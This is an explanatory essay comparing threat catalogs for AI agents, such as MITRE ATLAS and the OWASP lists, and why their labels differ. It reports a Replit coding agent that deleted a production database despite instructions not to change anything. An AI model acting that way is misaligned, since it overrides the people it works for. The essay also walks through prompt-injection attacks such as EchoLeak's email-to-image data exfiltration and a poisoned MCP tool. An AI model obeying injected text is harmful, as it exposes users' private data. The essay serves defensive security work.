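# How catalogs of attacks on AI agents are built and why they disagree

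## What a threat catalog contains, and one attack labeled in five catalogs

A threat catalog is a public list of attacks, risks, weaknesses or flaws in which every entry has a name and usually a number. Security teams use these lists to plan tests, choose defenses or warn each other about a flaw. Ordinary software has had catalogs since 1999. Catalogs for systems built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much newer, and their makers sort the same attacks in different ways.

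### Agents and prompt injection

An LLM application is any program that sends text to a language model and uses its output, such as a chatbot or a tool that summarizes email. In an agent, the model also chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. For example, it may search a mailbox, run code or change a database.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model follows as an instruction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the chat box, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in a web page, document, email or support ticket that the model will read. Indirect injection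 is the larger worry for agents because the attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to put text where the agent will find it.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything the system fetches, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as data. Direct injection puts the attacker's text in u, and indirect injection puts it in d. They also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which attacks the model's safety training to get content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. For example, someone who persuades a company's support bot to recommend a competitor has used prompt injection but not jailbreaking.

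### Five things a catalog can count

A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product. MITRE ATLAS (2026), MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems, includes CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in Microsoft's agent-building framework Semantic Kernel that made a search function run part of the user's input as program code. A weakness is the type of mistake behind such flaws, in any product. This one is running outside input as code, number 94 in the CWE list. Developers were making that mistake long before they had language models.

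A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of reaching that goal. In the ATLAS technique "LLM Response Rendering", the adversary gets a model to put private data into the address of an image, and the user's software sends the data to the adversary when it requests the image. The tactic here is exfiltration, which means getting data out. A risk category is a broader heading for a kind of harm or failure that builders should guard against. For example, "Excessive Agency", a category from the security nonprofit OWASP, covers applications that give a model more tools or permissions than its job requires.

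An incident is a recorded event in which something went wrong in a real system. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records it as a case of real loss. It doesn't fit naturally in a catalog of adversary techniques, because no attacker took part.

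The choice of unit also makes raw totals hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 records, but a campaign with many victims counts as one record, and a flaw and its later exploitation can count as two.

### Axes, hierarchies and crosswalks

A classification axis is the feature by which a catalog's makers sort its entries, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery route of the malicious text or the component it reaches. Damianakis and Psounis found more than a dozen earlier taxonomies of prompt injection and jailbreaking, with axes that included delivery route, attack stage and the security property compromised. They report that NIST, ATLAS and OWASP each use yet another axis and share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, so the same trick in an email and on a web page is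 one attack in their taxonomy but would be two in a catalog sorted by delivery route.

Most catalogs also have a hierarchy. ATLAS places techniques under tactics and sub-techniques under techniques. Prompt injection (AML.T0051), for example, is a technique under the tactic "Execution" and has the sub-techniques "Direct", "Indirect" and "Triggered". A crosswalk is a table that matches one catalog's entries to another's. OWASP (2026), for example, maps the risks in its latest LLM list to NIST's framework, ATLAS, CWE and its own list for agents.

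People who design taxonomies traditionally want every item to fit some class and no item to fit more than one. Catalogs of AI attacks have trouble with both requirements. In ATLAS, the "Direct" and "Indirect" sub-techniques describe how injected instructions enter, while "Triggered" covers instructions that wait for a user action or event. An instruction that sits in an email until a certain message arrives is therefore both indirect and triggered. ATLAS also lists the technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" under execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement, because an adversary may misuse an agent's tools for any of those ends.

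The second demand is easier to check with a crosswalk. When Kumar and colleagues matched their 487 records to OWASP's list for agents, 451 received at least one category and 36 fell outside the list's scope. Some records could receive several categories, but that doesn't necessarily mean the categories overlap, because one attack can combine distinct classes. Damianakis and Psounis describe the six classes in their own taxonomy as disjoint and say that a real attack often belongs to several at once.

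### The main catalogs

Six catalogs come up repeatedly. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) cover all software, and the other four concern AI. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists releases going back to June 2021, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research program, has since moved the catalog to monthly releases. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes another. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes one list for LLM applications and another for agents. More than 100 people worked on the agent list, according to OWASP (2025).

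| Catalog | Publisher | First edition | Latest edition | Unit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE Program | 1999 | Continuous | Vulnerability | Authorized organizations (CNAs), often the vendor |
| CWE | MITRE | 2006 | Several releases a year | Weakness | MITRE, with outside submissions |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | 2020, as ATLAS from 2021 | Monthly releases | Tactic and technique | MITRE, with outside submissions |
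| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST | January 2024 | March 2025 | Class of attack | NIST and invited co-authors |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | OWASP | August 2023 | August 2026 | Risk category | Volunteer experts |
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | OWASP | December 2025 | December 2025 | Risk category | Volunteer experts |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from an employee's own email and files. Before answering, it searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this with a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which in outline has four steps:

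1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like ordinary business text, and its wording gets the hidden instructions past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the attacker's instructions.
3. Copilot writes an answer that contains an image, with sensitive data inside the image's address.
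4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the security policy trusts, and the data reaches the attacker's server.

The attack is usually called "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything in the answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that the employee does have to use Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and knew of no case in which it had been used against customers.

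The ingredients were familiar by then. Willison (2025), in a note on the disclosure, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, presented it on behalf of the discoverers as a new exploitation technique, "LLM Scope Violation", which might turn up in other chatbots and agents. The central step already had a heading, though: MITRE ATLAS had listed indirect prompt injection since October 2023. These are EchoLeak's labels in the five catalogs:

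| Catalog | Label | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" | Microsoft |
| CWE | CWE-74, Injection | Microsoft |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case study AML.CS0059 | MITRE |
| | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093); Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001); RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000); LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Author's reading of MITRE's definitions |
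| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2023 edition | LLM01, LLM02, LLM06, LLM08 and LLM09 | Reddy and Gujral |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection, with a breach of privacy as the attacker's objective | Author's reading of NIST's categories |

The CVE entry does little more than identify the flaw. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces its one-sentence description, in which "Ai command injection" lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The description omits the email, the image and the trusted Microsoft service. The entry is enough for an administrator, because the CVE number leads to Microsoft's advisory and a tag marks Copilot as a service that only Microsoft hosts, so customers have nothing to install.

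The CWE label describes the underlying mistake. CWE-74 covers software that passes outside input to another component without neutralizing the parts that could change how that component interprets it. The definition, as given in stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), refers to assumptions about what counts as data and what counts as control, and a prompt injection breaks that kind of assumption. Microsoft used CWE-77, command injection, until 20 February 2026, according to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CWE-77 is a special case of CWE-74, so the correction moved EchoLeak one level up the hierarchy, to a more general class. A copy of the entry at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), still has the old label.

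In ATLAS, the attack is a sequence of four techniques, which the table lists in order: getting the text into the mailbox, having the model act on it, collecting internal data and sending the data out. MITRE's labeling of a similar attack supports the choice of the first technique. In ZombieAgent, a demonstration against ChatGPT, researchers also planted instructions by email, and ATLAS classes sending that email as AML.T0093.

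Reddy and Gujral also labeled the attack step by step, using five of OWASP's ten categories. They labeled the malicious email "Prompt Injection" (LLM01) and Copilot's retrieval of it next to internal files "Excessive Agency" (LLM08). In an earlier version of the attack, the answer contained a link that the employee would have had to click, which they labeled "Insecure Output Handling" (LLM02). An image later replaced the link, and they labeled it "Sensitive Information Disclosure" (LLM06). They gave the use of the trusted Microsoft service both of those labels. They labeled an instruction not to mention the email "Overreliance" (LLM09). The link and the image work in nearly the same way, but the link's label describes a cause and the image's label describes a consequence. The 2023 list contains both kinds of heading, so another analyst could reasonably have chosen differently. The codes also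 change between editions, and in the 2025 list LLM06 is "Excessive Agency".

NIST classifies attacks mainly by their route and the attacker's aim. Its taxonomy separates indirect prompt injection from attacks by the user, then divides indirect injection by what the attacker wants to damage. EchoLeak gets the privacy label because it was a theft of confidential data.

EchoLeak was a disclosure, an injection, a sequence of four techniques and a case of excessive agency. These labels can all be correct because they describe different aspects of the attack. An administrator checking whether the vulnerability is fixed needs the CVE number. A developer who wants to avoid the same mistake in another product needs to know the underlying weakness, and a team writing detection rules needs the techniques in order. OWASP's headings suit someone deciding what to review before a launch. NIST is more useful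 to a researcher comparing attacks by their aims.

EchoLeak has also produced some real contradictions, in which sources answer the same question differently. On the same severity scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes this gap. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the database's analysts made neither judgment. The labels CWE-77 and CWE-74 were also conflicting answers to one question. There is also a dispute over whether a researcher's demonstration like this one counts as a real-world incident.

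The different labels reflect four views of how to build a catalog. Some builders, such as OWASP, let practitioners vote on which risks matter most. Some record what adversaries do, and others derive categories from a model of the system under attack. A fourth group keeps a register of individual flaws and their root causes, modeled on CVE and CWE. The builders and their critics disagree about whether one classification can serve everyone, what evidence a new class of attack needs, whether the flaws of agents fit the rules of CVE and CWE at all, and whether tests and defenses also miss the attacks that catalogs omit.

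## The case for expert vote: the OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP asks a large group of practitioners which risks matter most and publishes the ten they rank highest. One argument for this method is that developers have little time for security reading, so a short ranked list will reach more of them than a complete one. Another is that experts can recognize a danger from demonstrations and experience before there are enough incidents to count.

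OWASP (2024) wanted the 2025 edition of its LLM list to tell people deploying LLM applications which risks to worry about first. It had in mind readers with "high information overload and a low attention span". The project writes mainly for software developers because, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, they connect critical systems and data to these models, so they should learn about the risks first.

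The second part of the argument was hard to dispute in 2023, because there was almost nothing to count. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks on the first list had been purely theoretical. Databases of ordinary software flaws, such as CVE, were little help. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Mello reports that Wilson compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. A developer can say yes or no to whether a program allows that. Every LLM takes in untrusted text, so the question is how vulnerable the application is and in what ways, and Wilson found that CVE descriptions record this badly.

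EchoLeak supports the case for expert vote. In October 2023, OWASP (2023) described an attack in which a web page tells a model to insert an image whose address contains a summary of the user's conversation. The browser sends the summary out when it loads the image. Fifteen months later, Aim Security reported EchoLeak, which used the same channel in Copilot. OWASP's document links to an earlier demonstration against ChatGPT, so its contributors didn't predict the attack from nothing, but they did tell developers about it without waiting for a victim.

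### The 2023 edition

The first draft of OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications came from ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023 Wilson collected papers and blog posts on the security of language models and used ChatGPT to summarize them. Wilson then gave it examples from OWASP's list for web applications and asked for a Top 10 in the same format. Wilson recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list in 2001, was encouraging when he received the draft, though Wilson hadn't told him how much of it ChatGPT had written.

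A group of volunteers then took over, with an eight-week road map. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the most important thing was to get some guidance out. The volunteers brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, which they cut to ten in several rounds of voting. OWASP (2023) published a first draft about a month after the start, when the group had more than 370 members. Sub-teams of at least 12 experts then examined each entry. In the next draft, OWASP (2023) merged two entries and used the open slot for a threat that had narrowly missed the first draft. OWASP published the final list in August, after a public review.

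Wilson already wanted better evidence. That autumn, Mello (2023) reported a plan to collect data on the likelihood and severity of each risk. Wilson expected the data would almost certainly change the list. Such data first affected the ranking almost three years later.

### The 2025 edition

The second edition took most of 2024 and had more stages:

1. **Survey.** More than 100 people answered questions about the existing list and about new areas to cover. Data privacy was their main concern.
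2. **Nomination.** By June, contributors had proposed 34 candidates. OWASP (2024) listed them all, including three rewrites of existing entries.
3. **First vote.** Voting on the candidates ran from June 16 to June 30.
4. **Merging and drafting.** The organizers combined or dropped candidates and assigned write-ups. By September, OWASP (2024) had 13 entries and planned to consolidate two of them.
5. **Final vote.** OWASP (2024) put 12 entries on the October ballot and let each voter choose ten.
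6. **Publication.** The list came out in November 2024.

The final ballot could therefore remove only two entries. Most of the selection happened earlier, when the organizers decided which candidates to group together. They had the results of the first vote, but grouping candidates depends as much on editorial judgment as on vote counts.

Two of the 34 candidates concerned the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One covered attackers extracting these instructions, and the other covered using them to get around the model's restrictions. In July the newsletter's editor, Krishna Sankar, suggested dividing the subject among three existing entries. OWASP (2024) instead gave it a separate entry, "System Prompt Leakage", explaining that there had been real exploits and that the community had strongly requested the entry.

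#### The cost of stopping at ten

OWASP had 34 candidates and asked in the June newsletter whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40. It kept the limit of ten, and some subjects no longer had their own headings. According to Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents, OWASP made "Model Theft" part of "Unbounded Consumption" and divided "Insecure Plugin Design" between "Excessive Agency" and "Supply Chain" (Respan, 2026).

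Merged entries can be hard to use. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, who had contributed to the 2023 list, still thought the new one was a net good but criticized several entries. rharang found that "Unbounded Consumption" combined runaway costs with copying a model through its answers, which needs different defenses, and that "Sensitive Information Disclosure" mixed leaks of training data with leaks of user input. rharang also thought much of "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which concerns the search systems that fetch documents for a model, could have gone under prompt injection, excessive agency or supply chain.

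In 2026, OWASP added no categories and placed new attacks under existing ones. For example, it put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and insecure code from coding assistants under output handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have split up the list for no gain. This is a fair answer for someone who reads the entries in full, but it's less helpful to a team that records only the ten codes, because a test for hidden audio instructions and a test for a malicious email then look the same in its reports.

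The limit also applies only to the headings. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* puts the 2026 document at 122 pages, up from 46. A developer with little time will read the ten titles and perhaps a few entries, so a title that covers too much is a bigger problem here than in a reference work.

#### Who votes

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, a poll of 169 people, asked which of the 2023 risks worried them most for the immediate future. Insecure output handling got 40% and prompt injection only 13%. Immediate worry isn't quite the same as importance, but this group's order was very different from OWASP's. Campaigning also played a part in the vote. In September 2024 Sankar used the newsletter to ask for votes for an entry on retrieval-augmented generation, and called this a "shameless plug". The subject made the final list as "Vector and Embedding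 Weaknesses".

A more serious concern is that many of the contributors sell security products. Eleven companies, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and HiddenLayer, were sponsoring the project when the 2025 edition came out. OWASP told potential sponsors that supporting the project would enhance their reputation as leaders in the field. One sponsor, PromptArmor, said it had also contributed its own threat research. Wilson works for a security company too.

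Scott Clinton, the project's co-lead, replied that sponsorship helps OWASP to keep its guidance "open and neutral". The 2023 contributors also included academics, cloud providers and hardware makers, and OWASP put the raw results of the June 2024 vote online. These are reasonable protections against a company buying an entry. They do less to prevent a milder bias. People who sell a defense think about the risk it addresses all day, and may well overrate that risk in good faith. Publishing the vote results doesn't correct for this bias, but comparing them with evidence from outside the group might.

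### The 2026 edition

OWASP made such a comparison for the August 2026 edition. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It sorted them with classifiers, and 6,639 had enough detail to receive a category. OWASP calls all of them incidents, but a record in a vulnerability database shows that a product had a flaw, not necessarily that anyone exploited it.

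The vote makes up three-quarters of the score and the records one quarter. A small example with invented ranks gives an idea of how far a quarter can move an entry. Suppose that ten risks, A to J, each have a rank from the vote and a rank from the records. The score is 0.75 times the vote rank plus 0.25 times the record rank, and the lowest score wins. Voters put J last, but J is the most common risk in the records. Each of the other nine is one place lower in the records than in the vote. A to F keep their places, and the rest of the invented table looks like this:

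| Risk (invented) | Vote rank | Record rank | Score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 7 | 8 | 7.25 | 7 |
| J | 10 | 1 | 7.75 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 8.25 | 9 |
| I | 9 | 10 | 9.25 | 10 |

J rises only two places, although its ranks in the vote and the records are as far apart as possible. With equal weights, it would have tied for fifth.

OWASP's real calculation is probably more complicated than the example's formula. Under that formula, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the records would score 3.5 and rank below a risk that came second in both, which would score 2. But prompt injection kept first place even though the record counts alone would have put it outside the top ten. The real score may therefore reflect the size of the margins in the vote as well as the order.

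The project's leaders deliberately gave the data a low weight. They told ReversingLabs that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a weight of one quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the two sources were far apart.

#### The web list as a precedent

OWASP's list for web applications also combines data with expert opinion, but in nearly the opposite proportions. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories using data from more than 40 partner organizations and the other two from a survey of practitioners. It used the survey because test data lags behind. A new type of flaw appears in the data only after someone has discovered it, worked out how to test for it and built the test into tools. The latest web list, from 2025, draws on data from more than 2.8 million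 applications, according to Respan.

The web data is also better because contributors report how many applications they tested, so OWASP can calculate what share had a given flaw. The LLM records have no comparable total. A category with few records may be rare, hard to detect, or something that companies fix without telling anyone. The precedent supports combining data with judgment, but it doesn't justify giving the LLM records the same weight as the web data. A weight of one quarter seems defensible for now, and the case for raising it will depend on whether anyone starts collecting test results on a similar scale.

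#### What moved

Respan's comparison of the three editions gives these positions:

| 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
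| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and on this entry the vote matched the records. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects a change in how companies use models. Most early applications were chat windows or performed a single step, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputed the ranking in the same article. He argued that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave the system less secure.

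Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth. The 2023 version was about denial of service, where an attacker makes a system unavailable, while the new one emphasizes cost. An attacker can send a cheap request that sets off a long chain of reasoning and tool calls that the victim pays for. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that limiting the number of requests is not enough against this, and that OWASP now recommends spending caps as well.

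OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to cover everything that an application puts into the model's input without showing it to the user, such as developer instructions, tool descriptions and internal policy documents. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it, and to keep passwords and other secrets out. The new name partly addresses rharang's complaint that "leakage" sounds like an accident to prevent, when the real mistake is relying on the prompt to stay secret.

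Improper Output Handling fell the furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP had widened it. Among other things, it now covers software that automatically loads outside content mentioned in a model's answer, which was the last step in EchoLeak. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent, and that output handling had not become safe.

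#### Using the list as a checklist

Improper Output Handling's fall to number 10 shows how ranks can mislead. A team that only has time for the top five will skip the EchoLeak channel, and the low rank gives no sign that the risk has grown. Codes can also mislead because their meanings change. LLM06 now means Unbounded Consumption, its third meaning in three editions, so an old test report that uses the code is ambiguous unless it names the edition.

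In its defense, OWASP says it never intended the list as a standard. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* likewise notes that the list imposes no rules or certification requirements. Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline anyway. Vendors encourage this. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, for example, calls the list "the baseline checklist to test against". But some of the ten categories can't be tested in the usual way. A tester who only talks to a chatbot can learn something about prompt injection but very little about where the model's training data came from. Respan therefore advises testers to report such categories as untested instead of counting them as passed.

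A short numbered list gets much of its reach from how easily people can turn it into a checklist, so it is hard to separate that reach from the risk of misuse. It would still be unfair to blame OWASP for every misuse of its list.

### The Top 10 for agents

In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its LLM list covers models used as components of applications, while the agentic list covers models that can act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to affect other systems.

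The agent list grew out of "Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations", a guide that OWASP first published in February 2025. Its contributors started from a threat model, a description of an agent's parts and how an attacker could abuse each one, and arrived at 15 threats. Over the following months the project condensed this and other guidance into ten entries. OWASP (2025) reports that the list's 100-odd contributors spent more than a year on research and review. Vendors were again well represented, and one of the list's leaders worked at the security company Tenable. But this time a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated the work.

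| Code | Entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker benefits from the agent's credentials or permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside part is malicious or altered |
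| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that it shouldn't |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored information affects later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful |
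| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose |

Going from 15 threats to ten lost some detail, as such cuts usually do. The earlier guide listed agent actions that nobody can trace afterwards as a separate threat, but the Top 10 does not. Prompt injection is first on the LLM list but has no heading of its own on the agent list, where it is a means to several of the ten threats, most obviously hijacking an agent's goal or poisoning its memory.

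The line between component and actor is clear enough in simple cases. In EchoLeak, Copilot looked up documents and wrote an answer, so the incident seems to belong on the LLM list. The coding agent that deleted a database on Replit was plainly an actor, but "Excessive Agency", an entry on the LLM list, would also describe that case well. OWASP has added cross-references between the lists and, according to Respan, advises people to read both because many real incidents fall on the line between them. A team building an agent therefore has 20 headings to consider, which weakens the argument from limited attention.

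Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems in April 2025. It also relies on expert judgment, but it has no ranks and no limit of ten. It lists more than two dozen failures, separating security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that other AI systems already had. The longer list leaves room for slow or unusual harms that would be unlikely to be voted into a top ten, such as an organization handing so much work to agents that its staff no longer know how to do it themselves. But without ranks, a developer who has one afternoon for security can't tell from the taxonomy which failure to look at first.

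## The case for recording what adversaries do: MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS suits someone watching a company's systems for an attack in progress, who needs to know what attackers do and what traces they leave. A heading such as "Excessive Agency" can remind a developer to remove permissions from a model, but it is less useful for spotting an attack. MITRE draws ATLAS entries from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and other security groups.

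The SesameOp backdoor shows what a concrete record can add. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets an attacker keep control of a machine. Many backdoors fetch their orders from a server that the attacker runs, which defenders can block once they find it. SesameOp fetched its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, so its traffic could pass for that of an ordinary AI application. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, contributed to the ATLAS case study of the attack (AML.CS0042), which led to a new technique, "AI Service API" (AML.T0096). A security team that has read the entry can search for machines that contact an AI service for no good reason.

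Teams can also rehearse an attack once someone has described it step by step. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a MITRE project has produced code for practice attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. Users can choose which model to attack, so a team could repeat the exercise after an upgrade and compare the results.

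A common list of methods also helps analysts compare attackers and test assumptions about them, because it lets them describe every attack in the same terms. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the AI-assisted hacking attacks that Anthropic had investigated over a year to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The results led them to question the usual assumption that an attacker's skill or range of techniques is a good guide to how dangerous the attacker is.

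*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalog for planning as well, on the grounds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or turn the review into box-ticking.

### The structure inherited from ATT&CK

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK and kept its hierarchy of tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, so people who know one can read the other. Both list mitigations, or defenses against particular techniques. An ATLAS case study describes one attack as a series of techniques. MITRE publishes all this in a standard machine-readable format, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* points out that security software can import it automatically.

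In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers ways of reaching a model, from using a public product to obtaining the model's full internals. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a stand-in for the target model and testing attacks on it. Many of the techniques in ATLAS are ordinary ones, like phishing and using stolen passwords, because people who attack AI systems use those too.

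The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK is unclear. ATLAS includes the SesameOp case, even though the attacker used the AI service as a channel and didn't target it. In October 2026, MITRE added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

ATT&CK has far more evidence behind it than ATLAS. Its October release covers 227 techniques for company networks, 178 groups of attackers and 57 of their campaigns. ATLAS has a few dozen case studies, and some, like EchoLeak, are researchers' demonstrations. Readers of secondhand summaries can easily miss this, because Vectra AI describes the case studies as real-world attacks and EC-Council, which trains security professionals, counts "57 real-world case studies".

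### One theft as a sequence of techniques

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Anyone can publish a tool for it, known as an MCP server. In 2025 someone published a server that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. The early versions worked as users expected, but a later one also sent its publisher a hidden copy of every email. MITRE cites this as a real case of data theft through a poisoned tool. Under MITRE's definitions, the attack has three main steps:

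1. Initial access: a user installs or updates the server, which brings in the attacker's code. The technique is "AI Supply Chain Compromise", with the sub-technique "AI Agent Tool" (AML.T0010.005). Publishing harmless versions first, to gain users, is a technique of its own, "AI Supply Chain Rug Pull" (AML.T0109).
2. Execution: the agent calls the tool to send a normal email and thereby runs the hidden code. This is "Poisoned AI Agent Tool" (AML.T0011.002).
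3. Exfiltration: the tool sends the extra copy to the attacker. The closest technique is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

The third label fits imperfectly. Zenity describes that technique as using prompts to make an agent send data out through one of its tools. The Postmark thief needed no prompts, because the tool copied the emails whenever the agent used it normally.

Even so, a company could stop the theft at more than one point in the sequence. It could review each new version of a tool before installing it, and it could compare the recipients the agent chose with those on the email that was actually sent. OWASP's heading "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" covers the same theft but mainly points to the first defense.

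### The maturity field

MITRE doesn't wait for a real attack before it adds a technique. Since release 5.0.0, in September 2025, it has given each technique a maturity level, which tells readers how strong the evidence is. MITRE ATLAS defines three:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system |
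| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident |

In March 2026, MITRE added "Agentic Resource Consumption" to ATLAS. In this technique, an attacker plants instructions that make an agent waste computing power, such as a request to summarize the same text 1,000 times, and the victim pays the bill. MITRE rates the technique as feasible, so defenders can prepare for it without assuming that criminals already use it.

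The levels also show roughly how much of ATLAS rests on real attacks. In the July 2026 release, 120 techniques and sub-techniques have numbers up to AML.T0075. Of these, 52 are realized, 53 are demonstrated and 15 are feasible, but many of the realized ones are general hacking methods. Only 28 of the 120 apply exclusively to generative or agentic AI. Six of those are realized, 20 are demonstrated and two are feasible, so most have been carried out only by researchers so far.

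Some of the ratings are hard to defend. MITRE rates "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" as only feasible, yet the entry cites several reported frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. "Extract LLM System Prompt" is rated feasible, while a sub-technique for discovering the system prompt, which is nearly the same thing, is rated demonstrated. OWASP had given system prompt leaks their own heading in its 2025 list partly because of real exploits. It seems safest to treat a level as a minimum, since stronger evidence may have appeared after MITRE assigned it.

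A maturity level also doesn't measure how often a technique is used. A technique that one attacker used once gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. Direct prompt injection is labeled realized and indirect injection only demonstrated, which doesn't mean that builders of agents should worry more about the direct kind. The field can help a team separate proven threats from possible ones, but the team still needs a ranking like OWASP's to decide what to fix first.

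### Growth since 2021

ATLAS grew slowly at first. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the website's launch note, lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Four months later, MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists the same number of techniques and two more case studies, one about models in mobile apps and one about antimalware software. This was about a year before ChatGPT's release, and the catalog mainly covered attacks on systems that classify or predict things.

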